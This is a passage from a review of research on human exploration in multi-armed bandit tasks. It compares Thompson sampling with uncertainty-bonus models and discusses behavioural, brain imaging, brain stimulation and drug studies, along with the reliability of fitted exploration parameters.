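The learning part of the model matters just as much. Dalin Guo and Angela Yu tested this in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* by re-analysing the choices of 21 people who each played 128 games with three arms. Each arm's average payout stayed fixed within a game, and people were told this in the instructions. Each game began with forced choices, which in half of the games showed people four payouts from one arm, two from another and none from the third.

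Guo and Yu compared three ways of learning:

- a Kalman filter that treats averages as fixed
- a simple learner that moves its estimate a constant fraction towards each payout
- a learner that also lets every estimate drift back towards a central value on each trial, as if the arms might change

Each of the three learners was paired with softmax, with and without an uncertainty bonus. The bonus improved the fit for all three, and the learner that allows for change fitted best (p < 0.001 against each of the others). Among the models with a bonus, it fitted better than the simple constant-rate learner for 20 of the 21 people.

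The choice of learner also changed how the models explained people's choices. For the first free choice in games with unequal information, the winning model attributed more than half of the choices to uncertainty, meaning that the chosen arm ranked first only after its uncertainty bonus was added. The constant-rate learner attributed fewer choices to uncertainty and more to reward, while the filter with fixed averages attributed more to random noise than either. A researcher who assumes the wrong kind of learning may therefore mistake deliberate exploration of an unfamiliar arm for random exploration.

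This weakens any case for Thompson sampling that rests on leftover randomness. It is less clear that this strengthens the case for a bonus, because Thompson sampling was not among the candidate models and also favours unseen arms when there are three arms. Suppose a Thompson sampler has the starting belief that Guo and Yu gave their learners (a standard deviation of 18 points), and all three arms have the same estimate after the forced choices. It then takes the unseen arm 44% of the time, without a bonus.

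### A version of Thompson sampling with two additions

*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* compared Thompson sampling and UCB directly. Magda Dubois and Tobias Hauser registered their hypotheses in advance, and 580 people took part online. In their game, Maggie's Farm, people picked apples from three trees, and bigger apples were better. Before picking, they saw three, one or no earlier apples from each tree, and some trees were known to be poor because their earlier apple was small. They then had either one pick or six.

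The table gives people's first picks and the parameters of the winning model, which Dubois and Hauser fitted separately for the two game lengths.

| | One pick | Six picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the tree with the best earlier apples | 52.1% | 42.1% |
| Chose a tree with no earlier apples | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Chose a poor tree | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Share of choices that ignore all information (ε) | 0.099 | 0.134 |
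| Bonus for a tree with no earlier apples | 1.92 | 2.88 |
| Standard deviation of the starting belief | 1.09 | 1.19 |

The best model was Thompson sampling with two additions. The first is that some choices are "value-free", meaning that the person picks a tree at random and ignores everything she knows, as in epsilon-greedy. The second is a novelty bonus for any tree that nobody has picked from. Unlike an uncertainty bonus, it disappears after a single apple is picked. This model beat plain Thompson sampling by a wide margin (effect size 0.84, where the maximum is 1) and beat UCB with the same two additions by less (0.39).

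The model needs value-free choices because people occasionally pick from poor trees. Thompson sampling would hardly ever choose a tree that is clearly worse than the others, but an ε of 0.099 gives every tree on the screen at least a 3% chance. Some of these picks may not be exploration, since a participant who clicks without looking produces the same data. Inattention would not obviously make ε rise when more picks remain, though it could if people take less care over a pick that they can make up for later. Dubois and Hauser found, as they had predicted, that more impulsive people made more value-free choices, which fits both exploration and inattention.

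The novelty bonus reduces how much of people's exploration Thompson sampling can explain. Thompson sampling slightly favours an unknown tree when there are three trees, but people favoured it far more. The bonus was larger than the standard deviation of the starting belief, so it probably affected choices of untried trees more than the random draws did. All three parameters in the table, including the starting uncertainty, also rose with the number of picks left, even though people had seen the same apples. Under strict Thompson sampling, none of them would change.

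In this large study, sampling described the remaining choices better than a UCB bonus did once the models included these two additions. This is a weaker claim than "people use Thompson sampling".

### Seekers and avoiders

Some studies that looked for an exploration bonus found evidence against one. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* found that adding a bonus to a model made it fit worse on a six-armed restless bandit. This was possible because the researchers set the bonus equal to the person's uncertainty about the arm. With an adjustable weight, the model could not have fitted worse, because the weight could have gone to zero. The result rules out a bonus of that size but not a smaller one.

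Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, proposed that people want both to learn about the unknown, because it may hide something good, and to avoid it, because it may be dangerous. If the balance differs from person to person, a group's average response to uncertainty could be positive, negative or zero, depending on who took part.

A two-armed experiment with 56 French speakers tested this idea and controlled for several confounds. Each arm's average was 30, 50 or 70 points and jumped without warning about once every 24 trials, so people repeatedly became uncertain about the arms long after the arms had stopped being new. Payouts were equally noisy for both arms at any moment, so risk preference did not complicate the results as it does in the safe/risky task. Runs of four forced choices alternated with runs of eight free ones to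 weaken the link between an arm's reward and how well people knew it. The model predicted whether a person would repeat her last choice or switch, with a separate term for habit. Two more terms for the last surprise (how far the payout was from what she expected) captured win-stay, lose-shift.

The full model gave people's choices an average probability of 71.8% on data it had not been fitted to. The table shows how much this fell when the researchers removed a single term.

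| Term removed | Fall in average probability (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Difference in expected reward | 7.28 |
| Tendency to repeat | 5.72 |
| Last surprise, good or bad | 0.47 |
| Size of the last surprise | 0.19 |
| Relative uncertainty | 0.11 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 |

Habit influenced choices almost as much as reward did. The effects of uncertainty were reliable but tiny, and leaving habit and win-stay, lose-shift out of the model made relative uncertainty look more important than it was.

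On average, people slightly avoided the more uncertain arm, with a weight of −0.073 (p = 0.01). The standard error of 0.028 implies a standard deviation between people of about 0.21. If the weights are normally distributed, a little over a third of the participants were drawn to uncertainty and the rest avoided it. Estimation error accounts for only part of that spread, because participants did the task on two days, ten days apart on average, and the two estimates of each person's weight correlated at 0.49. More anxious people avoided uncertainty more (r = −0.32), in line with what Fan and colleagues found.

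A model with an uncertainty bonus can account for people who avoid uncertainty if it allows the bonus to be negative for some people. But a negative bonus can't explain why those people explore, so something else must lead them to try the other arm.

The result is less favorable to Thompson sampling. Under that rule, differences in reward should matter less when total uncertainty is high, but adding this interaction to the model did not improve the fit (t = 0.65). People relied more on win-stay, lose-shift when total uncertainty was high. A model that includes only V and TU treats these reactions to the last payout as random, so this habit could produce the flatter slope that other studies attribute to Thompson sampling.

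The researchers measured uncertainty as the chance that the learner's best guess about an arm's level is wrong, but Thompson sampling uses the standard deviation. They also multiplied the reward difference by total uncertainty, where Thompson sampling divides by it. These approximations could hide a weak slope effect. Still, this is one of the few studies that looked for the effect with habit in the model, and it found none.

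### Avoiding uncertainty when it is greatest

People differ in how they respond to uncertainty, but the same person may also seek it at one moment and avoid it at another. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, removed immediate reward to study exploration by itself. Their 194 participants explored an imaginary room with four tables, each holding two decks of cards. The two decks on a table had different proportions of, for example, blue and orange cards. On each trial, people chose between two of the tables and turned over one card, which paid nothing. After an unpredictable number of trials, they learned which colour was worth money and tried to pick the better deck on every table, earning 25 cents per correct answer.

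Abir and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a table. A person could pick the table where she expected to learn the most from the next card, the one she was most uncertain about, or the one where she had seen the fewest cards. Uncertainty predicted choices best. When they fitted the models to each person separately, uncertainty predicted choices better than expected learning for 125 people and worse for 58, and the comparison was inconclusive for 11. The number of cards seen predicted choices poorly, because people kept returning to the tables they found hard, where they had already seen the most cards.

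This preference reversed when people knew very little about both tables on offer. Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty in nats, where complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question is 0.69, so the total for two tables can be at most 1.39. When the total was below 1.28, people went to the more uncertain table, and above that they strongly preferred the table they knew better. A person who is about 66% sure which deck is better on each table is at this threshold. About 22% of trials were above it.

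Abir and colleagues suggest that people avoid uncertainty to save mental effort. Avoidance was associated with faster decisions, and people who were better at seeking uncertainty also avoided it more when it was highest (r = 0.43). In their reply to reviewers, Abir and colleagues report that, after they held constant how much each person sought uncertainty, people who avoided it more did slightly worse on the test. Avoidance therefore slightly reduces learning, which people may accept in exchange for easier decisions.

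Repetition could again look like uncertainty avoidance, because at the start of a round, a person who stays at the table she has just tried is choosing the table she knows better. People who repeated their choices more also avoided uncertainty more when it was high. A reviewer also suggested adding perseveration to the list of strategies, but Abir and colleagues declined because someone who only ever repeats is not exploring. Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, since the task offered a random pair of tables on each trial and the pair often didn't include the last table chosen.

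The standard bonus can't easily explain these results, because it has the same sign however uncertain the person is overall. In the hybrid formula, the weight on RU would have to change from positive to negative as TU rises. A study that estimates one weight per person averages over low and high TU, so its estimate depends on how much time people spent in each. Thompson sampling makes no prediction here, because the tables give no rewards to sample. People still explored in an orderly way, so they must have some means of tracking uncertainty and acting on it that doesn't involve sampling rewards.

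### Exploring with no reward at stake

Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, compared exploration with and without reward in the same people. Participants drew coloured shapes from two bags. Each bag gave mostly blue or mostly orange shapes, in a ratio of two to one, and both bags could have the same main colour. A sequence lasted 8, 12, 16 or 20 draws, and the three versions of the task differed only in their instructions. The figures in the last column come from the 31 people who did all three versions.

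| Version | Target colour known in advance | What earns a reward | Drawn to the more uncertain bag | Share of people who sampled one bag first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Yes | Every draw | No | 12% |
| Find | Yes | Naming a bag of the target colour at the end | Yes | 35% |
| Guess | No | Naming a bag's main colour at the end | Yes | 81% |

In the Match version, which is an ordinary bandit, people's choices followed the target colour and showed no preference for the more uncertain bag (p = 0.88 in the confirmatory group of 27). That preference appeared when the reward moved to the end of the sequence. People tended to repeat their last choice in every version, and the strength of this tendency did not differ reliably between versions.

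With two arms, Thompson sampling also predicts no preference for the uncertain arm when the estimates are equal. The Match result is therefore evidence against the bonus account but not against Thompson sampling. It doesn't support Thompson sampling either, because softmax makes the same prediction and Alméras and colleagues did not include a term that makes choices more random as total uncertainty grows. The groups were also small. Fan and colleagues needed hundreds of people to detect a preference that moved choices from 50% to 51%, and a group of 27 would almost certainly miss an effect of that size.

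In the Guess version, most people first drew repeatedly from one bag until they were about 75% sure of its colour, then did the same with the other, and only then drew from whichever bag they were less sure of. An ideal sampler would draw from the more uncertain bag from the start. People's behaviour here looks a lot like the avoidance that Abir and colleagues found. In both tasks, people who knew almost nothing kept choosing the option they had begun to learn about, and they switched to seeking uncertainty at roughly similar levels of confidence (about 75% here and about 66% in Abir's task). Abir and colleagues describe this behaviour as avoiding uncertainty, while the other group describes it as reducing uncertainty about one option at a time.

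The second description changes how to interpret repetition in other experiments. Drawing again from the same bag teaches a person more about that bag, so early repeats can be a form of exploration. A model that counts every repeat as habit would miss this, and a model with no habit term would attribute the same repeats to a dislike of uncertainty. Alméras and colleagues could separate exploration from habit because their model allowed for both an initial sampling phase and a constant tendency to repeat. In the Guess version, the model needed both to reproduce people's choices.

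## Brain imaging, stimulation and drug studies

Habit, imperfect learning and reactions to the last payout can all make choices look like Thompson sampling, and choices alone often can't rule them out. Brain studies offer other evidence. If one treatment changes directed exploration and another changes random exploration, the two kinds of exploration probably depend on different processes. If people draw random values before they choose, brain activity might reflect those draws.

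### The safe/risky task in the scanner

Tomov and colleagues looked for both. Their 31 participants, aged 18 to 35, played the safe/risky task during functional MRI, a scan that measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons in an area become more active. Each person played 32 games of ten choices, with two seconds for each choice.

People preferred the risky arms, as shown by the large difference in intercepts between RS and SR games (F = 21.0, p = 0.000005). The evidence for Thompson sampling was weaker. The choice function was flatter between two risky arms than between two safe ones, as Thompson sampling predicts, but the difference was not quite significant (F = 3.4, p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, which is plausible, since Gershman and Tzovaras found a much clearer difference in 116 people.

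By contrast, the hybrid model's weight on V/TU was clearly above zero (t = 4.47), like the other two weights. The two analyses probably gave different results because the slope comparison pools all ten choices of a game, while V/TU changes from trial to trial and jumps once a person has tried both safe arms and the choice becomes easy.

Tomov and colleagues also checked parameter recovery by simulating choices from 1,000 sets of weights, and the fitted weights matched the originals almost perfectly (r > 0.99). But they drew the original weights from a distribution with a variance of 10, so a typical weight was 2 or 3, about 500 times the 0.005 they estimated for V/TU in people. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the method recovers a weight that small.

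### Relative and total uncertainty in the prefrontal cortex

For each trial, Tomov and colleagues calculated what an ideal learner would believe, then looked for brain regions where activity rose or fell with relative uncertainty (RU), total uncertainty (TU), V or V/TU. They used the absolute values of RU and V because the choice of which arm to call arm 1 is arbitrary.

They expected two regions in the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to matter most. These were the rostrolateral region, near the front tip, and the dorsolateral region, higher up and further back. Using a different task, David Badre and colleagues (2012) had linked the first to relative uncertainty and the second to total uncertainty.

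A whole-brain search gave only partial support. Activity rose with total uncertainty in the dorsolateral region, but also in the parietal cortex, insula, thalamus and several other areas. The rostrolateral response to relative uncertainty was no longer significant after correction for the number of places searched. Tomov and colleagues then tested only the two spots that Badre's group had reported, averaging the signal within 10 millimetres of each.

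| Region (right side) | Response to relative uncertainty | Response to total uncertainty | Difference between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rostrolateral | p = 0.003 | p = 0.58 | p = 0.006 |
| Dorsolateral | p = 0.48 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.09 |

The locations tested came from an earlier study, so they could not have been chosen for showing the strongest effects in the new data. The rostrolateral region responded to relative uncertainty and reliably less to total uncertainty. The dorsolateral region responded to total uncertainty, but its response to relative uncertainty was not reliably weaker.

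Total uncertainty is also hard to separate from the start of a game. The ideal learner's total uncertainty is always 14.1 on the first trial and never above 5.3 after trying both arms. Any brain region that is more active when a new game begins, for example because the person is paying more attention, will therefore seem to respond to total uncertainty.

### Predicting choices from brain signals

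A person's uncertainty on a given trial may differ from the ideal learner's, perhaps because she missed a payout. Tomov and colleagues tried to estimate her own uncertainty from the brain scan. They took a region's signal on each trial, removed what the other terms in their analysis explained, and converted the rest into an estimate of RU or TU. They added this estimate to the hybrid formula, which should then predict her choices better if the region represents the uncertainty she uses.

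The table gives the Bayesian information criterion for each version, where lower is better.

| Signal added to the hybrid formula | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6,410 |
| Relative uncertainty from the rostrolateral region | 6,407 |
| Total uncertainty from the rostrolateral region | 6,421 |
| Relative uncertainty from the dorsolateral region | 6,419 |
| Total uncertainty from the dorsolateral region | 6,359 |
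| Relative uncertainty (rostrolateral) and total uncertainty (dorsolateral) | 6,359 |

Each region's signal improved the formula's predictions only when the researchers treated it as the kind of uncertainty they expected to find there. The improvement was slight for the rostrolateral signal (3 points) and substantial for the dorsolateral signal (51 points). Even so, adding both signals raised the average probability that the formula gave to people's actual choices only from 71.6% to 71.9%.

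Tomov and colleagues set up and tested the conversion on the same recordings. They argue that this isn't circular because they calculated the uncertainty terms without using people's choices. But their analysis of the scans included a control term for trials on which the person chose arm 1, so the decoded signal is not completely independent of choice. Lapses of attention could also explain part of the dorsolateral result. When people's minds wander, their prefrontal activity may change and their choices may follow the estimates less closely, even if the region has nothing to do with uncertainty.

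### Looking for the random draws

Tomov and colleagues next looked for the brain area that combines these quantities into a choice. They used the weighted sum in the hybrid formula as a decision value, which is far from zero when one arm is clearly preferable. Activity varied with the size of this value only in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that people answered with. Activity there was higher when the decision value was close to zero and the choice was hard.

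This link disappeared when the researchers controlled for reaction time. They suggest that reaction time and decision value are related because the brain accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, which takes longer for hard choices. A simpler possibility is that the motor cortex is active for longer when people respond more slowly. Reaction time and decision value together explained the signal better than either did alone, which gives some support to the evidence accumulation account.

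Motor cortex activity was also used to test for sampling. If the brain calculated choice probabilities from the formula, it would have to compute V/TU, and activity in some area should track that ratio. The whole-brain search found no such area. A Thompson sampler never calculates the ratio because it only compares two draws. The difference between the draws has a variance of TU², so if the motor signal reflects this difference, it should vary more around its expected level when total uncertainty is high.

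To test this, Tomov and colleagues squared the part of the motor signal that their model had not explained and correlated the result with TU² across each person's trials. The correlations were positive on average (t = 2.06, p = 0.05), which they describe as consistent with a sampling mechanism in the motor cortex.

The result is right at the usual threshold for significance. A t of 2.06 with 31 people means the average correlation was about 0.37 standard deviations above zero, so if the correlations are normally distributed, about a third of people had a negative one.

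The timing of uncertainty is a problem here too. TU² is 200 on the first trial of a game, between 100 and 114 on the second, and at most 28 once the person has tried both arms, so the correlation depends heavily on the first two trials. A message announcing the new game appears shortly before them, and the analysis had no separate term for the brain's response to it. Any leftover response would make the unexplained signal larger on the same trials where sampling predicts more scatter.

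The failure to find a V/TU signal is weak evidence as well, because the same search found no area that followed V, even though people's choices depended on V. V/TU is also hard to detect because it is so much larger between two safe arms than between two risky ones that a region whose activity levels off at some maximum would not follow it closely.

If people choose by sampling, total uncertainty should also affect average motor activity. When two arms have equal estimates, the gap between the draws averages 4.2 points at a total uncertainty of 5.3 but only 1.4 points at 1.8. A wider gap makes the comparison easier, so if motor activity falls as the gap grows, it should be lower on average when total uncertainty is high. The whole-brain search found the opposite in the neighbouring premotor cortex. That region may do something else, so the result doesn't refute sampling, but the imaging data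 as a whole support it only slightly.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Brain imaging can show that activity correlates with uncertainty, but not that people need that activity to explore. Tomov and colleagues therefore proposed disrupting each region in turn. Disrupting the rostrolateral region should affect only directed exploration, and disrupting the dorsolateral region only random exploration.

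In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation on the right frontopolar cortex, also called the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. A coil held against the scalp delivered 600 pulses in 40 seconds, which can make the cortex underneath less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants then played 160 games of the Horizon Task, which took about 43 minutes. In a control session at least five days earlier or later, they received the same pulses at the top of the head.

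The researchers first planned for 16 people, then raised the number to 31 after reviewers' comments. They excluded five who performed at chance in both sessions, and one did not return, leaving 25.

After frontopolar stimulation, people chose the less familiar arm less often in long games but not in one-choice games (p = 0.036 for the interaction). The fitted information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points. Stimulation did not detectably change how often people chose the lower-paying arm in equal games of either length (p = 0.28 for the interaction), and the fitted noise did not change either.

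This version of the task did not keep the payouts on the screen, so stimulation might have harmed memory, but poorer memory should have affected one-choice games too. More seriously, the researchers added participants after they had a first set of results, which makes a false positive more likely, and the p-value of 0.036 was already close to the usual 0.05 cutoff. They also didn't test whether the effect on directed exploration was larger than the effect on random exploration, and finding that one is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish a difference.

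The location of the stimulation is imprecise as well. Zajkowski and colleagues aimed higher than the spot where Badre's group had found the response to relative uncertainty, to keep the coil from sitting uncomfortably close to the eyes. By the published coordinates, their target was about 24 millimetres from that spot and about 28 millimetres from the dorsolateral spot. They acknowledge that the pulses may have affected neighbouring or connected areas. If the dorsolateral region does control random exploration, it is a little surprising that stimulation at this distance did not change it.

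Toghi, Chizari and Khosrowabadi (2024), in *A causal role of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in random exploration*, tested the other half of the prediction by using the same type of stimulation on 25 people who did the Horizon Task. Inhibiting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced random exploration and left directed exploration unchanged.

Together, the two experiments look like a double dissociation, in which each region affects one kind of exploration and not the other. But Tomov and colleagues expect suppressing the dorsolateral region to make people less sensitive to differences in value, because a lower weight on V/TU in the hybrid formula makes the choice function flatter. In the second experiment, Toghi and colleagues found that people became more sensitive to reward. Both groups use "reduced random exploration" to describe these opposite changes in behaviour.

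Thompson sampling could produce the result that Toghi and colleagues found, but softmax choice explains it at least as well. If the dorsolateral region supplies the uncertainty that sets how widely a person's draws scatter, and stimulation lowers that uncertainty, her draws would stay closer to her estimates and her choices would follow reward more closely. However, the Horizon Task measures random exploration as the extra variability in long games, and a plain Thompson sampler is no more variable in long games than in short ones. A softmax chooser could show the result if she normally chooses more randomly when she has more choices left, and does this less after stimulation.

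In *TMS-EEG evidence links random exploration to inhibitory mechanisms*, Chizari, Navi and Khosrowabadi (2025) combined magnetic pulses with scalp recordings of electrical activity and also linked random exploration to the dorsolateral region. Two of the three had worked on the previous study, so replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

Weak electrical currents have given less consistent results. *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex* reports an attempt to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex with current through the scalp while people switched between strategies in a changing environment. The researchers expected more exploration than under sham stimulation but found no difference in the randomness of choices or the number of exploratory trials. Their task did not separate directed from random exploration, so this null result doesn't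 directly contradict the magnetic stimulation studies.

### Noradrenaline drugs

Noradrenaline is a chemical messenger that reaches most of the brain. According to one influential theory, steadily high levels of it make choices noisier, which would make it a natural candidate for controlling random exploration.

Christopher Warren and colleagues tested this in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*. They gave 22 students 40 mg of atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart. About three hours after taking the pill, the students played a version of the Horizon Task with one, six or eleven free choices.

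As the researchers had predicted, atomoxetine affected random but not directed exploration, but it reduced random exploration instead of increasing it. Choice noise grew less with the horizon on the drug than on placebo (p < 0.01 for the interaction). In equal games, for example, noise rose from 4.2 points with one choice to 9.6 with eleven on placebo, but only from 4.4 to 7.1 on atomoxetine. In equal games with six choices, however, noise rose slightly more on the drug. The information bonus did not change (p = 0.78 for the same interaction).

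Warren and colleagues offer several explanations. Noradrenaline may reduce noise. The drug may have offset tiredness, since the students had already spent hours on other experiments. The drug may also have strengthened short bursts of noradrenaline release more than the steady level, and it raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. An earlier study by Marieke Jepma and colleagues found no effect of reboxetine, another drug that raises noradrenaline, on exploration in a four-armed task.

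Magda Dubois and colleagues used drugs with more specific effects in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*. They assigned 60 people to three equal groups. One group took 40 mg of propranolol (which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor), another took 400 mg of amisulpride (which blocks some dopamine receptors), and the third took a placebo. The participants then played Maggie's Farm, the game with three apple trees, 400 times.

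The propranolol group picked from poor trees less often than the placebo group (p = 0.005) and made the same choice more often when a game was repeated (p = 0.001). Amisulpride had no clear effect on either measure. The best-fitting model was again Thompson sampling with a novelty bonus and a share of value-free choices, and only the value-free share was lower on propranolol (p = 0.002).

Neither drug had a detectable effect on the part of the model that represents Thompson sampling. The standard deviation of people's starting beliefs, which determines how widely a sampler's draws scatter, was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.94), though with only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The clearest drug effect was on choices that ignore beliefs altogether, so it provides no evidence about how people sample from their beliefs. Dubois and colleagues argue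 that these choices are not just lapses, because they became more common when more picks remained and were no faster or slower than other choices.

The same drug had a different effect on foraging. Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, gave 69 people the same doses of propranolol or amisulpride, or a placebo. Participants harvested apples from a virtual tree whose yield kept falling, and decided when to spend time walking to the next one. Propranolol slightly weakened the influence of the last harvest on this decision (p = 0.050), which suggests noisier choices. Amisulpride made people more responsive to the size of the harvest, the walking time and how fast the yield fell.

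These results don't show a single role for noradrenaline. Raising it made choices less random in the Horizon Task, and blocking some of its receptors made them slightly more random in the foraging task. These two findings agree, but blocking the same receptors made choices more consistent in the Maggie's Farm task. Each task defines randomness differently, so the drugs may have affected different processes that are all called random exploration.

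Pupil size, an indirect sign of noradrenaline activity, does not resolve this question. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* reports that pupils were only marginally larger before exploratory choices (p = 0.086). Among those choices, pupil size did not vary with the difference in value, the difference in information or the number of choices left.

### Dopamine drugs

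Gershman and Tzovaras linked dopamine genes to both kinds of exploration, but genetic differences between people can't show how changing dopamine affects the same person. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Karima Chakroun and colleagues tested 31 men three times, a week apart. The men took 150 mg of L-dopa in one session, 2 mg of haloperidol (which blocks a type of dopamine receptor) in another, and a placebo in the third. Each time, they made 300 choices in a restless four-armed bandit task while in a scanner.

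L-dopa reduced directed exploration, although the researchers had expected it to increase both directed and random exploration. The share of choices that went to the arm with the largest uncertainty bonus, when that arm didn't also have the highest estimate, fell by 2.8 percentage points compared with placebo (p < 0.001). Random exploration did not differ significantly across the three sessions (p = 0.58). Haloperidol, which the researchers had expected to reduce both kinds of exploration, had no clear effect, possibly because a low dose can increase dopamine release as well as block dopamine's effects.

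Chakroun and colleagues also tested for uncertainty-scaled randomness by adding a term for it to a model that already included an uncertainty bonus, perseveration and softmax noise. The term made predictions slightly worse. On choices not used for fitting, the model gave the options people chose an average probability of 54.9% with the term and 55.0% without it. This counts against Thompson sampling, and because the model accounted for perseveration, the result can't have come from mistaking repeated choices for an effect of uncertainty. But total uncertainty may vary too little in a restless bandit for the effect to show, since people don't start over every ten trials as they do in the safe/risky task.

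In the scans, frontopolar activity was higher when people explored than when they exploited, as in earlier studies. But the researchers found no difference in brain activity between directed and random exploratory choices. The drugs did not change the activity linked to exploration either.

After these planned tests found no significant effects, Chakroun and colleagues looked for brain areas whose activity tracked overall uncertainty about the four arms. On placebo, activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex rose with this uncertainty, although only at a lenient statistical threshold. L-dopa weakened this link, most clearly in the left posterior insula (p = 0.031 after correction for the whole brain). They suggest that rising uncertainty normally prompts people to check a neglected arm, and that L-dopa delays this.

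In the safe/risky task, activity in parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex also rose with total uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues link total uncertainty to random exploration, while Chakroun and colleagues link it to directed exploration. A brain signal for total uncertainty therefore doesn't show whether a person uses that uncertainty for random or directed exploration.

### What separate brain systems can show

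The stimulation experiments are the best evidence that directed and random exploration are at least partly separate processes. Disrupting one region changed people's preference for the less familiar arm, and disrupting another changed how variable their choices were. A single process, such as putting less weight on reward in long games, would not easily produce both results. However, the stimulation evidence comes from two groups of 25 people, and the drug studies add uncertain support because the drugs' effects differ so much between tasks.

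Even a well-established dissociation would not identify the random process, because any source of variable choices, not only sampling from beliefs, could depend on the dorsolateral region. The distinguishing feature of Thompson sampling is that choices become more variable as total uncertainty rises. The Horizon Task keeps total uncertainty nearly constant, so neither stimulation experiment tested for this pattern.

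Stimulating the dorsolateral region during the safe/risky task, or during Fan and colleagues' task with stable and fluctuating arms, would test more directly whether the region sets the spread of people's draws or controls randomness in general. If it sets the spread, stimulation should change the noise in their choices a lot when they know little about both arms and hardly at all when they know both well. If it controls randomness in general, the noise should change by about the same amount in both cases.

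## Whether the measured strategies are stable and distinct

The gene, drug and anxiety studies treat each person's fitted weights as a description of how that person explores. But fitting the model produces weights for everyone, including people who follow some other rule.

A weight measures a strategy only if it passes three checks. First, fitting the model to simulated choices has to recover the weights that generated them without confusing one with another (parameter recovery). Second, the weight should be stable, so that people who score high still score high weeks later. Third, it should agree across tasks, because someone who seeks uncertainty in general should do so in more than one game.

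Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, ran all three checks on the same people. They recruited 357 people online, of whom 236 passed checks on attention, understanding and performance. Six weeks later, 175 came back and passed again. Each session lasted about 80 minutes and included three tests of working memory (the ability to hold and update information in mind), five questionnaires and three bandit tasks:

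- a two-armed bandit like Fan and colleagues' task, with 30 games of ten choices, but without labels showing which arms drifted
- a Horizon Task with 80 games, in which past payouts did not stay on the screen
- a restless bandit with four arms and 200 choices

They fitted the hybrid model to data from the two-armed task. In the restless bandit, they estimated one weight on value and one on uncertainty, and in the Horizon Task, they used the change in each weight between short and long games.

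### Two weights that do the same work

To test whether the weights could be recovered, Witte and colleagues simulated choices using the weights they had estimated for their participants, so the simulated weights were of realistic size. Each weight was recovered reasonably well on its own. But in the two-armed task, the recovered weights on V and V/TU correlated at −0.79, so simulated participants with a high recovered weight on one tended to have a low recovered weight on the other. The correlation was −0.88 in the estimates from people's real choices.

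If total uncertainty is 4 points on every trial, for example, V/TU is just V divided by 4. A person with a weight of 0.2 on V and none on V/TU then has the same choice probabilities as a person with a weight of 0.8 on V/TU and none on V. So does anyone in between, such as a person with weights of 0.1 on V and 0.4 on V/TU. No amount of data could tell these people apart.

Suppose total uncertainty is 3 on half the trials and 5 on the other half, and one arm always looks 4 points better. The person who uses only V picks that arm 79% of the time throughout. The person who uses only V/TU picks it 86% of the time when uncertainty is low and 74% when it is high. With 150 choices at each uncertainty level, chance moves the gap between the two rates by about 5 percentage points, so a 12-point gap is only narrowly detectable. For the person in between, the gap is only 6 points.

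Total uncertainty (TU) varied in Witte and colleagues' task, but not enough to separate V clearly from V/TU. Across trials, the two correlated at between 0.83 and 0.94 on average, depending on the condition. By the usual regression formula, correlations that high make the margin of error on each weight 1.8 to 2.9 times as large as it would be if V and V/TU were uncorrelated.

In the group averages, nearly all the weight was on V/TU (0.60 in the first session and 0.57 in the second), and almost none was on V (−0.01 and 0.03). When Witte and colleagues removed V/TU from the model, the weight on V rose to 0.13 and 0.18. People were responding to value, but in the full model the weight on the Thompson term, V/TU, included that effect.

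This could support Thompson sampling, because the looser version of the rule, Φ(w₃V/TU), has no separate V term. With about 70,000 choices in the first session, the group average can favour one of two similar terms even when no individual's choices are enough to tell them apart. Witte and colleagues dropped V/TU because it duplicated V, not because it predicted choices badly. But habit, or anything else that makes people more consistent in later trials, would also favour V/TU over V.

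The weight is also smaller than the 1 that the strict rule requires. Witte and colleagues estimated it at 0.60, but they used a logistic curve in place of Φ, which makes weights about 1.7 times as large, so their estimate corresponds to roughly 0.35 in the formula used so far. People chose as if their draws scattered nearly three times as widely as an ideal learner's.

Tomov and colleagues, by contrast, estimated a much larger weight on V than on V/TU, because games with two safe arms force the weight on V/TU towards zero. In Witte and colleagues' task every arm had noisy payouts, so V/TU stayed moderate. The weight on V/TU therefore depends heavily on the task, and differences in it between experiments are weak evidence that one group of people samples more than another.

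### The same people weeks later

Researchers usually measure stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The ICC is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and 0 if scores in the first session don't help predict scores in the second. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and those from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate. The table gives the six-week figures from Witte and colleagues' study, including those in the supplementary information for *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*.

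| Task | Weight on value | Weight on uncertainty | Weight on V/TU | Share of choices that switch arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Restless bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 | not in the model | 0.56 |
| Horizon Task (change between short and long games) | 0.11 | 0.30 | not in the model | 0.69 |

How often a person switched arms was a more stable measure than any fitted weight. The questionnaires and memory tests were even more stable, at 0.72 to 0.89.

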